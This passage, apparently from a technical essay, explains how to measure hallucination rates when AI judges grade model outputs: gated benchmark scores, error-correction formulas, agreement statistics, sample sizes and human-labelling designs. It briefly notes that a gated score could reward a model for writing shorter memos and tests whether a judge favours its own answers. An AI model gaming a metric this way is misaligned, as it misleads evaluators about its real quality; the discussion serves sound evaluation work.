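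The leaderboard gives no all-pass rate without the gate, so it is unclear how much of that difference comes from the gate. The effect must be small for GPT-6.2 Astra, which averages 0.06 material hallucinations per task. At most about 6% of its tasks can contain one, so its score without the gate would be no higher than about 21%. The rest of its lost score comes from unmet criteria. The gate could have a large effect for Muse Spark. If its hallucinations were scattered at random, only about 19% of its documents would have none.

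Plotting the two middle columns shows more than the gated score does. For every other entry in the top 15, at least one of Astra for Law, Muse Wonder Full and Muse Spark meets more criteria with no more material hallucinations, at the published precision. A firm could choose among these three by deciding how many extra hallucinations it would accept for one or two more percentage points of criteria met. Few firms would choose Muse Spark.

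Gates penalize long documents most, because a memo with more claims is more likely to contain at least one material fabrication. A model could therefore improve its score by writing less. Harvey's long lists of criteria discourage this, because a short memo would probably miss some of them. A gate without a coverage requirement would reward short memos.

The all-or-nothing rule has a similar effect on long lists. A model with an independent 96% chance of meeting each criterion would meet all 57 only about 10% of the time. Artificial Analysis therefore also reports how often a document misses at most one or two criteria. The gate still applies to this near-pass rate, so a memo that misses two points can pass only if it contains no material hallucination.

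A gate also discards information. A document with one material hallucination scores the same as a document with ten, so a developer who removed nine of the ten would see no improvement. With 120 tasks, a score of 15% also has a margin of error of roughly six percentage points either way, so the gap between the top two models could easily be due to chance. The count of material hallucinations per task does reflect such improvements, and it distinguishes Muse Spark from GPT-6.2 Astra far more sharply than the gated score does.

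## Measuring and correcting the judge's mistakes

AI judges produce the hallucination counts in the legal benchmark and many of the fabrication rates in recent papers, but they make mistakes. A judge may report a fabrication where there is none or miss a real one. RIKER avoids this problem by using a program to compare each answer with a key, but most outputs have no key. An evaluator can instead have people label some of the outputs, use those labels to estimate how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, and correct the fabrication rate. This works for a single system if the labels are good, but it can make a comparison between systems worse if the judge makes different mistakes on each.

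### The correction formula

Sensitivity and specificity describe the accuracy of a judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts. Sensitivity, also called recall, is how often the judge flags an output that contains a fabrication. Specificity is how often it leaves a clean output unflagged.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 summaries contain a fabrication, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. It flags 18 of the 20, plus 5% of the other 980, which is 49 false alarms. The flagged rate is therefore 6.7%, more than three times the true rate of 2%. If π is the true rate, then:

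flagged rate = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)

Grouping the terms that contain π gives:

flagged rate = (1 − specificity) + π × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Solving for π gives the corrected rate:

corrected rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the summaries, this is 0.017 / 0.85, or 2%.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language models that judge other models' answers. The correction can change an estimate substantially. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a similar adjustment to a model's labels for 2,977 police incident logs lowered the estimated share with evidence of substance misuse from 12.8% to 5.0%.

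The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose flags are unrelated to fabrication. A low J makes the corrected rate unstable, because dividing by a small number magnifies errors in the numerator.

### Two judges on the same transcripts

Barański and colleagues had two language models judge Whisper large-v3's transcripts of the HALAS test clips, which people had already labelled by ear. The first three rows of the table are published figures, and the rest are calculated from them.

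| | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 30.1% | 50.0% |
| Recall (sensitivity) | 62.6% | 35.7% |
| Accuracy | 71.7% | 84.5% |
| True rate | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Flagged rate | 32% | 11% |
| Specificity | 73% | 93% |

The calculation works because every error the judge makes is either a miss or a false alarm. As a share of all clips, the misses are π × (1 − recall) and the false alarms are π × recall × (1/precision − 1). For GPT-4o mini, these add up to 1.83 × π. Its error rate is 28.3%, so π is about 15.5%. Gemini's figures give the same answer.

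For the same transcripts, the flagged rate is 32% with one judge and 11% with the other. The correction formula returns about 15.5% for both. This agreement does not test the formula, because the judges' sensitivity and specificity were estimated from the same clips. Testing it would require estimating them on one set of recordings and correcting the rate on another.

Gemini 2.0 Flash has the higher accuracy, but a judge that never flagged anything would also be right 84.5% of the time on these clips.

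Lee and colleagues show that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. Its misses and false alarms cancel out at a true rate of about 42% for GPT-4o mini and about 9% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. At a true rate of 15.5%, GPT-4o mini therefore overstates the rate and Gemini 2.0 Flash understates it.

Both judges are old models. Jasiński and colleagues tested a newer one, Gemini 3 Flash, on the same recogniser and got an F1 score of 49.3%, compared with about 41% for the older two. Adding a list of phrases that Whisper often invents raised the score to 56.2%, and ten labelled examples raised it to 58.7%, with an accuracy of 88.4%. If the true rate is again 15.5%, these figures imply a flagged rate of about 13%. The two rates are close because false alarms offset some of the misses, but the judge still missed almost half of the fabrications.

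### Why raw agreement misleads

Many papers report how often the judge and a person give the same label. To check their hallucination error rate (HER), Atwany and colleagues collected labels for 500 transcripts, which they chose from those with a WER above 60%. They report these raw agreement scores:

| Pair | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.71 |
| Person and GPT-4o mini | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.78 |
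| GPT-4o mini and Frieske and Shi's threshold rule | 0.10 |

The two models agreed with each other more often than GPT-4o mini agreed with the person, so they probably share some mistakes. A second AI judge is therefore a poor substitute for human labels. The scores also come from very bad transcripts, while HER covers good ones too.

Raw agreement is especially misleading when fabrication is rare. If 1% of outputs contain a fabrication, a judge that never flags anything agrees with the correct labels 99% of the time. Cohen's kappa removes the agreement expected by chance:

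kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The judge that never flags anything gets a kappa of zero. But kappa also changes with the fabrication rate, even if the judge stays the same. The table applies the judge from the summary example, with its 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, to two sets of outputs:

| | 50% fabricated | 1% fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement with correct labels | 92.5% | 95% |
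| Cohen's kappa | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Share of flags that are right | 95% | 15% |
| Youden's J | 0.85 | 0.85 |

A high kappa from a balanced validation set therefore does not mean most flags will be right in ordinary use. For even rarer content, a tiny false-alarm rate is enough to make the count unreliable. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) calculates that at a true rate of 0.1%, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of the flags wrong.

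In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend choosing judges by the average of sensitivity and specificity, which ranks them in the same order as J. They argue that the difference a judge measures between two systems is the true difference multiplied by J, so a higher J preserves more of it. In their example, 8.3% of 1,000 outputs violate a policy. Judge B is more accurate than judge A (90% against 85%) but has a lower J (0.49 against 0.61).

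That advantage is smaller than it looks because A's extra false alarms also add noise. Based on the published counts, the margin of error after correction is almost the same for both judges, and at a true rate of 1% it would be slightly smaller for B. When fabrications are rare, specificity matters more than the judges' equal averages suggest.

Recent judges do well on some tasks. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026), GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro all gave the same verdict on about 98% of short answers. Open-ended responses are harder to judge. In *MSI-Bench* (2026), a test of voice assistants, an AI judge agreed with people on 82.6% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.63. People agreed with each other slightly less often, on 79.3%.

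*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge responses from four models, including itself. The judge agreed with people on 90% to 93% of each model's responses, with kappas of 0.82 to 0.88. It scored its own responses 2.0 percentage points higher than people did, and the other models' responses 0.9 to 1.5 points higher. This difference is too small to establish that the judge favours itself.

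### Wrong references, garbled text and fluent text

A judge that relies on a faulty reference will flag correct output. Listening to the audio does not always settle what the speaker said. The HALAS annotators marked 14% of the clips as inaudible. Judges that search for sources face a similar problem. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) tested AI agents on finding errors in legal citations, and 19.9% of the court opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or lacked page numbers.

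A reference can also be correct but too short. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, had three open models answer 300 closed-book questions each. A person labelled an answer as a hallucination if it contradicted the reference or contained a false detail, which applied to 45% of the 900 answers. AI judges then labelled the answers under two instructions, one asking whether the reference supported everything in the answer and the other asking whether the answer was factually correct. The published counts give these results:

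| Judge | Instruction | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flagged rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Supported by the reference | 99% | 24% | 86% |
| GPT-5.4 | Factually correct | 88% | 85% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Supported by the reference | 89% | 83% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Factually correct | 86% | 89% | 44% |

Under the first instruction, GPT-5.4 flagged true details simply because the short reference did not mention them. Claude was much more lenient with the same wording. This strict instruction would suit summaries of a supplied document, but for closed-book questions the reference is only an answer key.

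Garbled output causes a different kind of false alarm. A judge given only text may treat "good monkey" as unrelated to "Gurmukhi", although the two sound alike. Mishearings probably caused many of GPT-4o mini's false alarms on the HALAS clips, but the published results do not break them down by cause. An automatic detector that Zhou and colleagues used for synthetic speech similarly flagged too many rare words, and only about 49% of its flags were right.

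A judge that often mistakes misheard words for fabrication penalises recognisers that mishear more. Suppose two recognisers each invent text in 2% of transcripts, but one mishears words in 10% of transcripts and the other in 40%. If the judge catches every fabrication but also flags 40% of the misheard transcripts and 1% of the clean ones, the measured fabrication rate is about 7% for the first recogniser and 19% for the second. An evaluator can detect this bias by measuring specificity separately on transcripts that contain misheard words but no invented text.

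Judges are more likely to miss fluent inventions. Gemini 3 Flash's F1 score on the HALAS clips fell from 58.7% to 32.8% without a reference transcript, because it had to look for text that seemed out of place. Even with the reference, the language-model judge found only 40% of the single-word inventions. These results show that a judge can overlook text that reads naturally, but they don't establish that fluency itself affects its verdict.

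An evaluator could test whether writing style affects the judge by rewriting the same claims in smooth and clumsy language and checking whether the verdicts change. Valjakka and colleagues ran a similar test for added detail. When they removed the extra detail from answers, the false-alarm rate under the strict instruction fell from 52.9% to 23.2%.

### Correcting a comparison between systems

A judge's sensitivity and specificity can differ between systems, so measuring them once and reusing them for every system can make a comparison less accurate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports an example in which Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on a set of biology questions with known answers. According to the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, Gemma was 12.7 points behind. Correcting the verdicts with shared error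 rates increased that gap to 33.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 19.4 to 49.3. The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers, with a J of 0.09 compared with 0.38 for Qwen's.

The same thing happens with the hallucination labels from Valjakka and colleagues. The table uses GPT-5.4's verdicts under the better instruction and corrects them with its average error rates across all three models:

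| | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 51.0% | 38.0% | 13 points |
| GPT-5.4's flagged rate | 58.7% | 37.7% | 21 points |
| Corrected with shared error rates | 59.5% | 30.7% | 29 points |

GPT-5.4's specificity was 73% for Mistral's answers and 91% for Gemma's. The extra false alarms made Mistral look worse than it was, and dividing by J then enlarged the gap.

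Labelling outputs from each system avoids shared error rates, but the formula may then give very wide intervals. In the biology comparison, the interval ran from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 points ahead. Fiedler got better results with a method called prediction-powered inference, which starts from the human labels:

estimate = human rate in the labelled sample + λ × (flagged rate for all outputs − flagged rate in the labelled sample)

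The weight λ is close to zero for a poor judge, so the estimate relies mostly on the human labels. This method correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8. Fiedler advises evaluators to report J for each system and to weaken their claims if J is low or differs between systems.

### How many outputs to check

A system that sometimes fabricates can still produce a sample with no fabrications. If the true rate is π, the chance of finding none in n independent outputs is (1 − π)ⁿ. With 300 outputs and a true rate of 1%, this chance is about 5%, so a clean sample of that size still allows a true rate of about 1%. The 95% upper limit is approximately 3/n, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean outputs. Rates based on small counts are also uncertain. The severe error rate of 0.6% that Zhou and colleagues found in 706 recordings has a 95% confidence interval of 0.22%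 to 1.45%.

Comparing two low rates takes many more outputs. For a test with 5% significance and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), the number needed from each system is about:

n = 7.85 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)²

where a and b are the two rates. Telling 1% from 2% takes about 2,300 outputs per system if the judge makes no mistakes. With 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the flagged rates would be 5.85% and 6.7%, and detecting that difference takes about 12,800. With GPT-4o mini's error rates from HALAS, it takes about 240,000. These figures assume that the judge's error rates are the same for both systems, and no number of outputs will fix the comparison if they are not.

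Running both systems on the same inputs can reduce the number, because the evaluator can then compare them input by input. Zhou and colleagues did this with 706 sentences. Their detector flagged only the older system's output on 76 sentences and only the new system's on 50, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.026).

### A practical design

For rare fabrications, how the evaluator chooses outputs for human labelling matters a great deal. Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs with a true rate of 2%, the judge has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and people can label 2,000 outputs. The calculated 95% margins are:

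| Use of the 2,000 human labels | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Estimate the judge's error rates from a random sample, then apply the correction formula | ±1.3 points |
| Use the human rate in a random sample and ignore the judge | ±0.6 points |
| Label 500 flagged and 1,500 unflagged outputs, then weight the results | ±0.3 points |

The correction formula does worse here than human labels alone. Lee and colleagues prove that this can happen. Under their condition, when the true rate is 1%, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity must exceed 99% on both for the formula to do better than human labels alone. The formula is more useful when evaluators can reuse the judge's error rates on later outputs, provided those rates stay the same.

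The last row of the table uses the judge to decide where to look:

1. The judge labels all 10,000 outputs and flags 670.
2. People label random samples from both groups, using the original input and without seeing the judge's verdicts. They find 135 fabrications among 500 flagged outputs (27%) and 3 among 1,500 unflagged ones (0.2%).
3. The evaluator weights each share by the size of its group: 6.7% × 27% + 93.3% × 0.2% = 2.0%.

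The evaluator needs to repeat this for each system. Weighting also matters for the judge's error rates. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash missed none of the 46 unsupported claims that one annotator found among 101. But the judge had flagged about half of that sample, leaving only about 50 claims in which a miss could appear. Even with no misses among those, up to 6% of all unflagged claims could be unsupported. If the judge flagged only 10% of all claims, its sensitivity could be as low as about 63%.

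The people who label the outputs also make mistakes. If 1% of outputs contain a fabrication and annotators wrongly mark 1% of the clean ones, about half of their positive labels are wrong, so a good judge would appear to miss many fabrications. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to correct for known human error rates, but the method assumes that people and the judge make their mistakes independently, which is doubtful for a fluent fabrication that could fool both. Having a second annotator, and a third to settle disagreements, as in HALAS, is especially worthwhile for the rare positives.

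Evaluators need to keep the examples they use to improve the judge separate from those they use to measure it. *MISHAP-Bench* (Soi, Segalini and colleagues, 2026), a hallucination test for models that answer questions about audio, used 1,000 human-labelled responses to revise the judge's instructions and supply its examples. It then rechecked the judge's agreement with the human labels on the same set, which can make a judge look better than it will be on new responses.

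The margins in the table assume independent outputs, but claims from the same article or clips from the same meeting tend to share errors. If 300 articles supply ten claims each and errors within an article have a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 claims carry about as much information as 1,600 independent ones. An evaluator can allow for this with a bootstrap, drawing whole articles at random with replacement, recalculating the rate, and repeating this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the recalculated rates form the confidence interval.

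Each repetition should also resample the human-labelled data. Otherwise the interval leaves out the uncertainty in the judge's estimated error rates. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian attitudes in language models, resamples its human-labelled data when it corrects its judge's verdicts. When comparing two systems, the evaluator should draw the same articles for both.
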